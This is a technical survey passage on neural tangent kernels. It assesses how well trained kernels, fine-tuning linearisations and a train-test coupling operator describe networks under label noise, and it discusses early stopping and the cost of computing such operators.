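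But the after-kernel depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernel kept improving as they trained the network on more examples, up to about a million, even though they always fitted the kernel to just 500. When they instead fixed the kernel from a network trained on 64,000 examples and varied the number of examples for the regression, the exponent β was only 0.097, which means that ten times as much data removes only a fifth of the error. A single after-kernel therefore cannot reproduce the network's learning curve.

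Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that an after-kernel can also have lower test accuracy than the initial kernel. They trained ResNet18 on labels from the 400th eigenfunction of its initial kernel. The after-kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the network's. In their measurements, the kernel mostly changes by aligning with the training labels, which speeds up fitting whether or not it helps on new data. The match between the after-kernel's and the network's poor test accuracy is some evidence that the after-kernel captures the network's failures as well as its successes.

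*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) confirms the pattern in predictions of the critical temperatures of materials. In two comparisons, the network's errors were 2.11 and 7.20 kelvin, and its after-kernel's errors were about 6 per cent larger, at 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin. The initial kernel did substantially worse.

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, went further and trained the kernel directly. KARE stands for kernel alignment risk estimator, a formula that estimates the error of kernel ridge regression on new data using only the training set:

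$$\text{KARE} = \frac{\frac1n\,y^\top\left(\frac1n K_{SS} + zI\right)^{-2}y}{\left(\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\left(\frac1n K_{SS}+zI\right)^{-1}\right)^2},$$

where z is the ridge penalty and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying the top and bottom by z² makes the formula easier to read. The top becomes the mean squared training error, and the bottom becomes the square of the average share of a pattern that the ridge penalty leaves unfitted. If the regression leaves half of a typical pattern unfitted, the estimate is four times the training error.

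Schwab and colleagues optimized a network's parameters by gradient descent on this estimate. They used only the tangent kernel that the parameters define, not the network's output, and then ran ridge regression with the resulting kernel. Their largest comparison covered 121 small classification datasets from the UCI collection.

| Method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Kernel trained with KARE | 85.45 |
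| After-kernel of a trained network | 85.13 |
| Ridge regression with a tangent kernel fixed in advance | 82.70 |
| Neural network | 79.37 |

The lead over the neural network is less impressive than it looks, because Schwab and colleagues reported their trained kernels' best test accuracy over a grid of settings, which inflates the score. They took the results of the standard benchmark methods from an earlier paper. Both trained kernels had the same advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer, and they differ by only 0.3 points. In separate experiments with 1,000 training examples (handwritten 7s and 9s, and simulated particle collisions), the KARE kernel had a lower squared error than both the after-kernel and the network at the best ridge penalty.

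The KARE kernel predicts well, but gradient descent on the training loss did not produce it, so its accuracy cannot show that any network's test predictions followed that kernel.

A kernel may also score poorly because of limited numerical precision rather than a flaw in the kernel itself. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) applied full after-kernel regression, without a ridge penalty, to a network whose mean squared test error was already about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The result depended sharply on arithmetic precision because the kernel had directions with very small singular values.

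### Fine-tuning language models

A fixed kernel is more promising for fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns a new task. If the model's predictions are already nearly right, Chizat and colleagues' κ is small, so the kernel should change little.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). If a pretrained network solves the new task perfectly in the limit of infinite width, so that the output gradient vanishes, then the kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning in that limit. This assumption is plausible only if the task resembles pretraining. For a model trained to fill in missing words, classifying a film review can be made to resemble pretraining by adding a prompt such as "This is [MASK]" and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible".

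They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 10⁸ parameters, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The table compares fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent with regression on the pretrained model's kernel, on five of those tasks with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuning, % | Initial kernel, % |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 89.7 | 89.2 |
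| MR, film reviews | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC, type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The prompt for TREC, for example, was just a colon. When a new output layer was used instead of a prompt, the kernel trailed the fine-tuned model by up to 16 points on tasks where it had trailed by only 3 with a prompt.

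Similar accuracy was not enough, so Malladi and colleagues ran two further checks. The first inserted the fine-tuned parameters into the linearised model and tested whether this recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The second tested whether the average relative change of the kernel's entries was below 2. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met all the criteria. The thresholds are loose, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand. A kernel could pass the second check even if a typical entry nearly tripled. The first check also uses parameters that real fine-tuning found, so it doesn't show that training the linearised model would have reached the same solution.

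Adam needs a different kernel. Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam early in training with a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. For a single training example, the corresponding kernel is the dot product of the test point's gradient with the signs of the training point's gradient. This kernel performed similarly to the ordinary kernel on most tasks, but they cite concurrent work showing that, in general, no kernel can describe Adam late in training with large batches.

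**Low-rank adapters** (LoRA) fine-tune a model by freezing each weight matrix W and training a small correction BA, where B has only k columns and A only k rows. B starts random and A starts at zero. At initialization, the gradient with respect to B is therefore zero, and the gradient with respect to A is $B^\top$ times the full gradient for W. Each kernel entry is then a dot product of two randomly projected gradients. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so if k is large enough, the kernel is about the same as in full fine-tuning. The coupling operator is also about the same, even if the projection rescales all the kernel entries by a common factor.

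The theorem assumes that full fine-tuning already has a fixed kernel and that every weight matrix gets an adapter. If only some matrices get adapters, the kernel loses the contributions of the others, and the operator may change. In experiments on several tasks, prompt-based fine-tuning had similar accuracy with and without adapters, and the two kernels also had similar accuracy to each other.

For newer language models, the evidence for a fixed kernel is more indirect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites Malladi and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland as recent evidence suggesting a "near-linearized regime" for language-model fine-tuning. But Ren and Sutherland's formula, introduced at the start, describes a single update. Such a formula is accurate for small steps in any smooth network, so its accuracy doesn't show that the kernel stays fixed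 over thousands of steps. Malladi and colleagues studied a single model on few-shot classification with short outputs, which is far from training a current model to write long answers or to reason. According to the same overview, linearised networks also miss feature learning and often overestimate how much data a network needs.

### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Two models' accuracies limit how often their predictions can agree but do not determine it. In Arora and colleagues' table, the 11-layer network with pooling has an accuracy of 82.92 per cent and its kernel has 77.43 per cent, so the two must disagree on at least 5.5 per cent of the test images. If they never misclassify the same image, they disagree on 39.7 per cent.

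Fort and colleagues give a useful reference point between these extremes. If two classifiers with error rates p and p′ make independent errors among C classes, they disagree on an expected share of

$$p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the inputs. For the network and kernel above, this is 35 per cent. Fort and colleagues divided the measured disagreement by this share, so that 1 means unrelated errors and 0 means identical predictions. They used it to compare copies of one network that separated at some epoch and then trained on different minibatches. The later the copies separated, the closer their final predictions were. Applied to a network and its after-kernel, the same measure would show whether they make the same mistakes.

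When the outputs are numbers, two models can also have similar average errors but different predictions. In the materials experiment, average errors of 2.11 and 2.24 kelvin allow the average difference between the network's and the after-kernel's predictions to be anywhere from 0.13 to 4.35 kelvin. Schwab and colleagues describe the network's output as redundant once the after-kernel is known, because adding it to the regression did not reduce the error on new data. This result does not show whether the kernel reproduces the network's output at any given test point.

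Train-test coupling concerns individual predictions, so an operator that gives the right accuracy but the wrong test displacements has not captured how training on some examples changed the model's behaviour on others. Of the experiments here, only those by Lee and colleagues directly compare individual outputs from the start of training to the end, and they do so in the regime where theory predicts agreement.

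### The measurements side by side

| Setting | Kernel used | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: width 2,048, 256 CIFAR images | Network's initial kernel | Individual outputs over time | Close agreement |
| Lee and colleagues: residual network with 1,024 channels, all of CIFAR-10 | Linearised at the start | Individual outputs and accuracy | Close agreement |
| Arora and colleagues: 11 layers with pooling, all of CIFAR-10 | Infinite-width kernel | Accuracy | Kernel 77.43%, network 82.92% |
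| *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*: 320 CIFAR images | Infinite-width kernel | Accuracy | Kernel 36.57%, ResNet-34 33.15% |
| Vyas and colleagues: dogs against horses | Initial and infinite-width kernels | Learning-curve exponent | Kernels 0.185 and 0.213, network 0.307 |
| Vyas and colleagues: same task | After-kernel from the same number of examples | Accuracy | Close to the network |
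| Fort and colleagues: ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Linearised after 30 to 90 epochs | Test error | Matches 200 epochs of normal training |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues: labels from the initial kernel's eigenfunctions | Linearised at the start | Accuracy | Same ranking of tasks, kernel more accurate |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues: labels from the 400th eigenfunction | After-kernel | Accuracy | About the same as the network, well below the initial kernel |
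| Malladi and colleagues: RoBERTa-base, 14 tasks | Pretrained model's kernel | At least 90% of fine-tuned performance | 12 of 14 tasks |
| Schwab and colleagues: 121 UCI datasets | After-kernel and KARE kernel | Average accuracy | Kernels 85.13% and 85.45%, network 79.37% |
| *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*: critical temperatures | After-kernel | Error in kelvin | Kernel 2.24 and 7.61, network 2.11 and 7.20 |

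## What does the operator say about label noise and generalisation?

Training fits wrong labels by the same equations as correct ones, so the coupling operator passes the effects of both to the test predictions. How much the wrong labels harm those predictions depends on the size of the operator's entries and on how long training lasts.

### Bias and noise with a fixed kernel

Write the training labels as $y = f^*(S) + \varepsilon$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\varepsilon$ holds independent errors with mean zero and variance v. If the kernel is constant and the starting function is zero, the test prediction at time t is $F(t)\,y$, with $F(t) = A(I - e^{-K_{SS}t})$. Its error splits into two parts:

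$$F(t)\,y - f^*(Q) = \bigl[F(t)\,f^*(S) - f^*(Q)\bigr] + F(t)\,\varepsilon.$$

The bracket is the bias, the error that would remain if every label were correct. The last term is the noise, which averages to zero. Since F(t) doesn't depend on the label errors, the expected squared error at a test point is the squared bias plus v times the sum of the squared entries in that point's row of F(t).

In the model with three parameters and two training points, let the true labels be (1, 0) and the true test value be 1. At the end of training, the weights on the training labels are (1, −0.5), so the test prediction has zero bias and a variance of 1.25v from label noise. At time 1, the weights are (0.712, −0.237), so the variance is only 0.56v, but the squared bias is 0.083.

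| Noise variance v | Expected squared error at time 1 | At the end of training | Best stopping time | Error at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 1.8 | 0.106 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.187 |

Stopping at time 1 beats full training once v exceeds about 0.12. Some finite stopping time beats full training for any v above zero, because late in training the squared bias shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ while the noise variance is still rising by amounts proportional to $e^{-t}$. The second result assumes that training on correct labels gives exactly the right test value. If the true test value were 1.2 instead of 1, stopping early would help only for v above 0.13.

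The trade-off is much worse when the training inputs are nearly identical. The straight-line model with training inputs 1 and 1.1 and test input 3 has A = (−19, 20), so the noise variance is 761v after full training, compared with 2.4v at time 10. Full training on the labels 1 and 1.2 gives a test prediction of 5. If that is the true value, stopping at time 10 adds a squared bias of 7.6, but it still gives a lower expected squared error when the label errors have a standard deviation above 0.1, which is half the difference between the two labels.

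Litman and Guo prove the same split for any filter that fits a share between 0 and 1 of each pattern, including gradient flow and ridge regression. They measure error relative to the prediction that full training on correct labels would give, not relative to the true value. If the true value in the three-parameter example were 1.2, their risk would leave out the permanent error of 0.2.

### Noise that training never fits

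Suppose the straight-line model's training set contains the input x = 1 twice, with the labels 1 and 0. Both predictions settle at 0.5, and the remaining residuals of −0.5 and 0.5 do not affect any test prediction, as in the earlier example with the labels 2 and 0.

Litman and Guo call the space of such patterns the reservoir. It contains every vector h with Wh = 0, where W is the dissipation matrix. The signal channel is its orthogonal complement. In this example, the reservoir consists of the multiples of (1, −1). If both labels have independent errors of variance v, half of the total noise variance lies in the reservoir. The other half shifts the average label and reaches the test predictions. With ten copies of the input, nine tenths of the noise variance would lie in the reservoir.

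As the proof of the coupling theorem showed, an output gradient that starts as such a vector never moves the parameters, so Gh = 0 for every test set. This also holds if the optimizer rescales the parameter updates, though rescaling can change which patterns lie in the reservoir.

Directions with a small but non-zero dissipation obey a weaker bound. If h is a combination of eigenvectors of W whose eigenvalues are at most θ, then

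$$\lVert G h\rVert \le \sqrt{\lVert\Gamma\rVert\,\theta}\;\lVert h\rVert,$$

where Γ is the matrix from the earlier bound on test displacements. The two nearly identical inputs show how much protection this gives. By time 10, the direction in which their labels differ has a dissipation of 0.023, and $\lVert\Gamma\rVert$ is 21.9. A label error of length 1 along this direction can therefore move the test prediction by at most 0.71, and it actually moves it by 0.65. After full training the same error moves the test prediction by 27.6.

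Litman and Guo write in their abstract that near-zero eigenvalues trap noise in the reservoir. If an eigenvalue is small but not zero, the noise stays trapped only while the training time is short compared with one over the eigenvalue.

The slow directions can also hold signal. With the labels 1 and 1.2, the training loss falls from 1.22 to 0.0055 by time 1, but the test prediction takes until about time 730 to come within 0.5 of its final value of 5. A long delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking. In their overview, Litman and Guo attribute it to signal that moves out of the reservoir as the kernel changes. But the straight-line model has a constant kernel, and Amir proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long in that case. Stopping when the training loss levels off would protect this model from noise but also prevent it from generalising.

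### Splitting the test error of a network that learns features

For the squared loss, Litman and Guo extend the split to networks whose kernel changes. Let $P_{res}$ and $P_{sig}$ be the projections onto the reservoir and the signal channel. Then, with A the window operator from time 0 to T,

$$U_Q(T) - f^*(Q) = \bigl[U_Q(0) + A\,D\,(f^*(S) - U_S(0)) - f^*(Q)\bigr] + G P_{res}\,\varepsilon + G P_{sig}\,\varepsilon.$$

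The bracketed term is the bias. The term with $P_{res}$ is always zero, so label noise can harm generalisation only through the signal channel. The formula is exact for every run of gradient flow with the squared loss, but it is less useful for explaining the effect of noise than it seems.

**The reservoir is often empty.** If $K_{SS}$ is positive definite, W is too, so no non-zero vector satisfies Wh = 0 and all the label noise lies in the signal channel. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* cites a proof that the infinite-width kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs in fully connected networks with bias terms, at least two hidden layers and a suitable nonlinearity, such as any common non-polynomial one.

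The name "signal channel" is also misleading, since it covers every direction in which training removed loss, including memorised errors. Litman and Guo acknowledge this and propose ranking the directions by how much loss training removed per unit of complexity, where complexity could mean how much a pattern varies between neighbouring inputs. The ranking then depends on which measure of complexity the user chooses.

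**Under the squared loss, a network that fits every label has nothing in the reservoir.** A reservoir pattern satisfies $K_{SS}h = 0$ throughout training, so the residual along it never changes. If the training loss goes to zero, no residual remains in any direction, so the reservoir holds none of the label noise. Benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well, therefore cannot be noise sitting in the reservoir, as Litman and Guo describe it. The fitted noise is harmless only if G carries little of it to the test points.

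This can happen even when no direction is close to the reservoir. An example is a linear model with one shared parameter and one private parameter for each of 100 training points. Its prediction at a training point is the shared parameter plus that point's private parameter, and its prediction at a new input is the shared parameter alone. The true label is 1 everywhere, and the observed labels have errors with variance v.

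The kernel has the eigenvalue 101 once and the eigenvalue 1 ninety-nine times, so the reservoir is empty and the model eventually fits every noisy label. But for a new input, every entry of A is 1/101, so the prediction has mean 0.99 and variance 0.0098v. This is about as good as the average of the 100 labels, which has variance 0.01v. Most of each label's error is absorbed by that point's private parameter, which no new input uses. If a test input coincides with a training input, its prediction is the noisy label, with the full variance v.

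For a fixed kernel, Litman and Guo's formula gives the noise variance after full training, summed over the test points, as v times the sum of the squared entries of A. Overfitting is benign when this total is small relative to the number of test points. In their simulation, a model fitted pure noise exactly, and its test error grew in proportion to this total. The result fits an account in which the model has fitted all the noise and a small, predictable share of it reaches the test points. Litman and Guo interpret it in their caption as proof of the opposite, that the noise is trapped in the reservoir.

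The visibility of a direction also does not determine whether training along it helps. In the model with private parameters, error patterns that sum to zero have no effect on predictions for new inputs, while the average of the labels has a large effect, which helps if the labels are mostly right and hurts if they share a common error. Amir notes that neither a direction's visibility nor its contribution to the fall in the expected loss determines whether that loss rises or falls.

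Under feature learning, the operator depends on the label noise, because the kernel changes during training and G and W come from a run trained on the noisy labels. With a fixed kernel, we could average over the noise because F(t) doesn't depend on it.

The single-neuron network from earlier, started at a = 1, shows the consequence. Before training, it predicts 0 at the training input and 1 at the test input. Suppose these are the true values, so the bias term is zero, and the observed label is 1.414 or −1.414 with equal probability. As we saw, the test prediction ends at 2.828 in one case and 0 in the other, so its average is 1.414 instead of the true value of 1.

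The label errors average to zero, but their effect on the test prediction doesn't, because the operator is 1.293 after a positive error and 0.707 after a negative one. The term Litman and Guo call variance therefore contains a systematic error of 0.414. Their formula remains exact for each run, but we can't get the expected squared error by treating G as fixed and averaging over ε.

Litman and Guo also argue that minibatch training suppresses noise within the signal channel. The random deviations of minibatch gradients from their expected values partly cancel over many steps. With learning rate η and batch size b, their effect on the test predictions after training time T grows only like $\sqrt{\eta T/b}$, while the effect of a consistent signal grows like T.

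But a wrong label is wrong in every pass through the data, so its contribution is part of the expected gradient and does not cancel. For this contribution, Litman and Guo derive an effect of order $T/\sqrt n$ in directions of pure noise. They assume that replacing two training examples changes the gradient at one of them by only about 1/n. A network that has memorised noisy labels will usually violate this condition, because its gradient at a memorised example is zero, while a network trained without that example would still have a sizeable gradient there. The argument is therefore most convincing early in training, before memorisation.

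### Choosing when to stop without a validation set

If label noise harms generalisation, one remedy is to stop training before the model fits the noise. People usually choose when to stop by checking the loss on a validation set, which leaves less data for training. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* estimates the stopping time from the training data alone, for a fixed kernel and the squared loss.

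The method rests on an identity. Suppose we model the initial residuals, $y - U_S(0)$, as the sum of a random signal whose covariance is proportional to $e^{K_{SS}t} - I$ and independent noise of equal variance at every point. The best linear prediction of the signal multiplies the residuals by

$$(e^{K_{SS}t} - I)\,e^{-K_{SS}t} = I - e^{-K_{SS}t},$$

which is exactly the filter of gradient flow at time t. The training time therefore says how much of the variation in the labels we attribute to signal, and we can estimate it as we would any other variance in a statistical model. The method uses restricted maximum likelihood, a standard technique for estimating variances.

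Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $K_{SS}$ and $c_k$ the initial residual along the k-th eigenvector. The estimated stopping time solves

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,c_k^2\,e^{-\lambda_k t}}{\sum_k c_k^2\,e^{-\lambda_k t}} = \frac1n\sum_k \lambda_k.$$

The left side is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the labels lies along each eigenvector and discounted for training so far. If the labels were pure noise, the $c_k^2$ would be about equal and the two sides would already agree at time zero, so the rule would stop training before the first step. Signal along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues raises the left side, and training lowers it until the two sides are equal and the rule stops training.

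The rule assumes that signal lies mainly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which is not true in the three-parameter example. The labels (1, 0) have equal components along the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the rule stops training at time zero. With the labels (1, 0.2), it stops training at time 0.41. Two points are too few for a statistical estimate, but more data would not help if the signal were spread evenly over the eigenvectors.

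The paper proves that, as the training set grows, the ratio between the rule's expected squared error and the lowest error at any stopping time converges to 1. The theorem requires the signal to concentrate along eigenvectors with eigenvalues far above the average, and a substantial share of the eigenvalues to lie far below it. The label errors need not be Gaussian. An extension to new test points assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training inputs. This assumption is how a rule based only on training data can avoid Amir's example, in which the same run succeeds on one test input and fails on another.

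In three simulations with 1,000 training points, the rule had a slightly lower test error each time than stopping by a validation set: 0.1384 against 0.1391 in the first, 0.1456 against 0.1494 in the second, and 0.8207 against 0.8274 in the third. The best stopping times were 3.7 to 8.9 times later than the rule's, but the test error had nearly levelled off by then. The rule took 66 to 82 seconds, while the validation method took more than 9,800.

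The paper also uses networks with one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons to predict four clinical traits from blood proteins, with data from 42,054 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The errors are relative to each trait's variance.

| Trait | Steps chosen by the rule | Test error with the rule | Test error with a validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 138 | 0.3878 | 0.3887 |
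| Haemoglobin A1c | 72 | 0.8386 | 0.8395 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 33 | 0.8136 | 0.8147 |
| Body mass index | 140 | 0.3581 | 0.3596 |

The rule is slightly better in every case, but by so little that its practical benefit is saving time and data. These networks are wide and shallow, with 20 proteins as inputs, and in the simulations gradient descent closely followed the fixed-kernel prediction. The paper lists feature learning, classification losses and momentum as open problems. If the kernel changes substantially, its initial eigenvalues no longer describe what training will fit next.

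### Changing the training algorithm

Another approach is to change the algorithm so that the training error reliably estimates the test error. Lovig (2026), in *Decoupled Descent*, adds correction terms to gradient descent that cancel the bias from reusing the same data at every step. The training error then converges to the test error if the data come from a mixture of Gaussians and the number of examples grows in proportion to their dimension. On image features from CIFAR-10, the gap between the two errors narrows but does not close.

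Litman and Guo instead modify Adam so that it skips updates on which the examples in a batch disagree. Let μ be the mean of one parameter's gradient over a batch of b examples, and σ² its variance. The average product of the gradients of two different examples is

$$\mu^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}.$$

The rule updates a parameter only if its squared mean gradient exceeds the variance of its per-example gradients divided by n − 1, where n is the number of examples. When this condition holds, a small step computed from some of the examples tends to reduce the loss on the others. With 26 examples and a mean gradient of 1, for instance, the rule updates the parameter if the standard deviation is 4, since 16/25 is less than 1, but not if it is 6, since 36/25 is greater than 1. In practice, the optimizer estimates the variance from a running average over past batches and shrinks uncertain updates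 gradually.

On division modulo 97, a standard test for grokking, a small transformer took 5,950 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 29,450 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the labels swapped in 30 per cent of the pairs. The model recognised the preferred answer in clean data with an accuracy of 0.641, compared with 0.566 with AdamW.

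The guarantee behind the rule assumes that each batch is new to the model. The division experiment has only about 2,300 training problems, so the model sees each one many times, and the result there is supported more by experiment than by theory.

These successes do not test the coupling theorem either. The rule follows from expanding the loss over a single step and comparing the gradients of different examples, so it does not depend on the window operator. Both experiments also use a version of Adam, which the theorem does not cover, and neither compares a predicted test displacement with an observed one.

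## How can the operator be computed or approximated for a real network?

We can calculate a coupling operator by hand for a few training outputs, but with tens of thousands of examples, the training kernel may not fit in memory. Practical methods therefore differ mainly in which matrices they avoid storing.

### One checkpoint

The operator that takes the least computation is $A = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{+}$, with both kernel blocks calculated at a single set of parameters. With n training examples, m test examples and p outputs per example, $K_{SS}$ is np × np and $K_{QS}$ is mp × np. The table lists the memory needed for 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images, 10 classes and a network with 10 million parameters, in single precision (four bytes per number).

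| Matrix | Size | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| $K_{SS}$ | 500,000 × 500,000 | 1 terabyte |
| $K_{QS}$ | 100,000 × 500,000 | 200 gigabytes |
| $J_S$ | 500,000 × 10,000,000 | 20 terabytes |
| $K_{SS}$, if all classes share one kernel | 50,000 × 50,000 | 10 gigabytes |
| $J_S$, compressed to 10,000 columns | 500,000 × 10,000 | 20 gigabytes |

Language models are much worse. A thousand token positions with a vocabulary of 100,000 give 100 million outputs, and $K_{SS}$ would take 40 petabytes.

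Sharing one kernel between the classes also cuts the work of solving the linear system by a factor of 1,000, because that work grows with the cube of the matrix size. Neural Tangents does this by default, through its *trace_axes* option. The shortcut is exact in the infinite-width limit, where the kernel between two different outputs is zero and every output has the same kernel. The documentation recommends switching it off when computing the linearised dynamics of a particular finite network.

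Compression multiplies every sensitivity vector by the same random matrix, which approximately preserves dot products. If $\tilde J_S$ and $\tilde J_Q$ are the compressed Jacobians, the operator becomes

$$A \approx \tilde J_Q\,(\tilde J_S^\top \tilde J_S)^{+}\,\tilde J_S^\top,$$

and the matrix to invert has only 10,000 rows, which take 400 megabytes. The price is that the compressed kernel has at most 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so it cannot represent all the displacements of 500,000 training outputs.

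We can also avoid storing the kernel. The product $K_{SS}v$ equals $J_S(J_S^\top v)$, which takes one backward pass and one forward derivative pass over the training set. An iterative method such as conjugate gradients can find one row of A using only these products. The number of products grows roughly as the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $K_{SS}$ to the smallest.

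### Rounding errors

A large condition number also makes the computed operator sensitive to rounding. In the straight-line model with training inputs 1 and 1.1, $K_{SS}$ has rows (2, 2.1) and (2.1, 2.21), and its condition number is about 1,770. Rounding 2.21 to 2.2 changes the operator for a test point at x = 3 from (−19, 20) to (23, −20). With the labels 1 and 1.2, the test prediction at the end of training changes from 5 to −1. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so once the condition number reaches about $10^7$, the smallest eigenvalues consist mostly of rounding error.

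The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $K_{SS}$. With 0.01 added, the exact kernel gives a prediction of 2.71 and the rounded kernel 3.17. These nearly agree, but they are the predictions of ridge regression. The regularised matrix is also a poor substitute for A when applied to an observed change in training predictions. If the training predictions have moved by (1, 1.2), the test prediction has moved by 5, but the regularised matrix gives 2.71. Neural Tangents offers this constant as the option *diag_reg*, which is zero by default.

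Predictions for a finite training time are much less sensitive because the filter keeps tiny eigenvalues from having large effects early in training. Neural Tangents' *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict* finds the eigenvectors of $K_{SS}$ and combines the filter and the division by the eigenvalue into a single factor, $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. In the example, rounding the kernel changes the test prediction at time 10 only from 2.24 to 2.25.

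For predictions at the end of training (infinite time), the library solves the linear system by Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a product of two triangular ones. This is faster and loses less precision than computing eigenvectors. Getting predictions at both finite and infinite times requires both calculations.

### The window operator without its matrices

The window operator $GD^{+}$ requires the kernels from the whole run, and storing them all is rarely possible. Litman and Guo show how to multiply a vector by D, G or W without forming any of these matrices.

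To multiply by D and G, we send a vector h through the recorded run as if it were the output gradient at time s:

$$\frac{dz}{d\tau} = -B\,K_{SS}\,z, \quad z(s) = h, \qquad Dh = \int_s^T K_{SS}\,z\,d\tau, \qquad Gh = \int_s^T K_{QS}\,z\,d\tau.$$

To multiply by the transpose of G, we go through the run backward. For a vector ξ that selects a test prediction,

$$-\frac{dq}{d\tau} = -K_{SS}\,B\,q + K_{QS}^\top\,\xi, \qquad q(T) = 0, \qquad q(s) = G^\top \xi.$$

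Up to sign, q(τ) gives the response of the final test prediction to the output gradient at each time τ. One backward solve therefore gives a whole row of G, covering every training example. A forward solve gives only one column, so computing the same row that way would take one solve per training output.

In the two-stage run, the backward calculation starts with q = 0 at the end of training. At the start of stage two, q is (1/2, 1/2), because stage two moves the test prediction by half the sum of the two residuals. To go back through stage one, we multiply q by that stage's propagator, which has 1/4 and 1/2 on its diagonal, and add stage one's contribution of (3/4, 0). This gives (7/8, 1/4), the row of G we found earlier, without computing the propagator of the whole run.

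The forward solve can run alongside training because it uses the kernels in the order they occur. The backward solve needs them in reverse, so we have to save the parameters during training or repeat parts of the run. At 40 megabytes per checkpoint, 1,000 checkpoints of the 10-million-parameter network take 40 gigabytes. Saving all 78,000 steps of a 200-epoch run with batches of 128 would take 3 terabytes.

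Computing time is the larger obstacle. Each product with $K_{SS}$ covers the full training set and takes about as long as two epochs. With one product per checkpoint, a single solve takes as long as about 2,000 epochs, or ten times the original training. In practice the solve is slower than this, because the kernel's largest eigenvalues make $z$ change quickly between checkpoints. Computing a row of the window operator takes even longer, because we must solve $D^\top a = q(s)$ for $a$ with a least-squares solver, and each iteration requires one forward and one backward solve.

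For a run with 1,000 training outputs, storing the kernels is easier. Each one takes 4 megabytes, and we can form D and G directly.

### Adding up linearised steps

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, linearise the network afresh at every update. If $j_{k}(x)$ is the row of sensitivities of the prediction at x before step k and $\Delta w_k$ is the parameter change in that step, their telescoping model is

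$$\tilde f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_k j_{k}(x)\,\Delta w_k.$$

The model uses the actual parameter changes, so it works for minibatches, momentum, weight decay and Adam. Its only error is the second-order error $E_Q$ from curvature within each step, which Litman and Guo bound.

In the single-neuron network with the label 1.414 and a learning rate of 0.1, that error was 0.027, compared with 0.40 for a single linearisation at the start, evaluated at the trained parameters.

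Jeffares and colleagues made the same comparison with a three-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained with the squared loss on 1,000 MNIST images of 3s and 5s. With small learning rates, the telescoping model's average error on 1,000 test images was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than the single linearisation's. AdamW needed smaller learning rates than plain gradient descent for the same accuracy, because it takes larger steps.

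One derivative pass per step is enough to compute how the steps add up to the test displacement. Splitting that displacement between training examples also requires each example's gradient at each step. In one set of experiments with 1,000 training images of 8 × 8 pixels, each random seed took 36 hours on average to run across 22 network widths, with up to 300,000 steps per width. Jeffares and colleagues expect the computation to be impractical for very large networks and datasets without further approximation.

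Under the squared loss, the telescoping model also gives finite-step versions of D and G. In full-batch training, each step multiplies the residual vector by $I - \eta K_{SS}$, so sums over steps replace the integrals. The exact coupling theorem also holds for this model as long as η times the largest eigenvalue of $K_{SS}$ stays below 2 at every step, because the norm of the residual then never increases.

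Jeffares and colleagues use these matrices to write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the starting function. The weights for a test point are its row of G. They too note that the weights can depend on the labels when the kernel changes.

Jeffares and colleagues use the weights to calculate a number of effective parameters. They sum the squared weights for each input, average over a set of inputs, and multiply by n. The same sum of squares determined how much label noise reached the test predictions of a fixed-kernel model. In the earlier model with one shared parameter and 100 private ones, the fully trained network uses 100 effective parameters at its training inputs and only 0.98 at new inputs. Jeffares and colleagues found a growing gap of this kind in two experiments where test error behaved unexpectedly, one on double descent, in which test error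 rises and then falls again as networks get larger, and one on grokking.

### Path kernels

The path kernel from *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* collects the whole run into one kernel:

$$K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt, \qquad f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\,K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i).$$

The weight $a_i(x)$ is minus the average loss derivative of example i during training, weighted at each moment by the kernel between x and $x_i$.

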